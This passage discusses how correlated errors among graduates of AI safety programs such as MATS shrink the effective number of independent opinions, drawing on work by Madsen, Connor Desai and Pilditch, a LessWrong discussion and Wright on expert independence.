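If the errors of any two graduates have a correlation of 0.2, the opinions of 100 graduates are equivalent to about five independent opinions (100/20.8). Asking all 631 MATS alumni would hardly help, because at that correlation the number can never exceed five. Asking 50 people from each of two programs would give the equivalent of about nine independent opinions, if the two programs' errors were uncorrelated. The correlation of 0.2 is invented, and nobody knows the real one.

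Madsen, Connor Desai and Pilditch point out that sources are rarely truly independent, because they may share data, training or a background, or may repeat each other. Graduates of AI safety programs often share most of these. Many had read the same books before they applied, and a program that prefers a certain kind of applicant can make its graduates' errors more alike before it teaches them anything.

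People who start from the same information can still add evidence if they check the reasoning separately. *Should you discount multiple opinions which are based on the same information*, a LessWrong forum discussion, gives the example of friends comparing answers after a maths exam. They all saw the same question, but if several good mathematicians separately got pi, pi is more likely to be right. Ten fellows who each worked through the case for AI risk and looked for gaps therefore provide more evidence than ten who accepted it in a seminar without checking it.

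In *The Value of Independence between Experts*, Wright distinguishes between deciding for oneself and having a different perspective. He argues that both make a mistaken consensus less likely because they expose the group to more varied criticism. A fellow who argues with her mentor is deciding for herself, but different perspectives are harder to find in a program that recruits mostly from computer science and mathematics. A machine learning department has the same problem. An outsider would probably learn more from a few people who trained in different places and can each explain what would change their mind than from another hundred graduates of either the program or the department.
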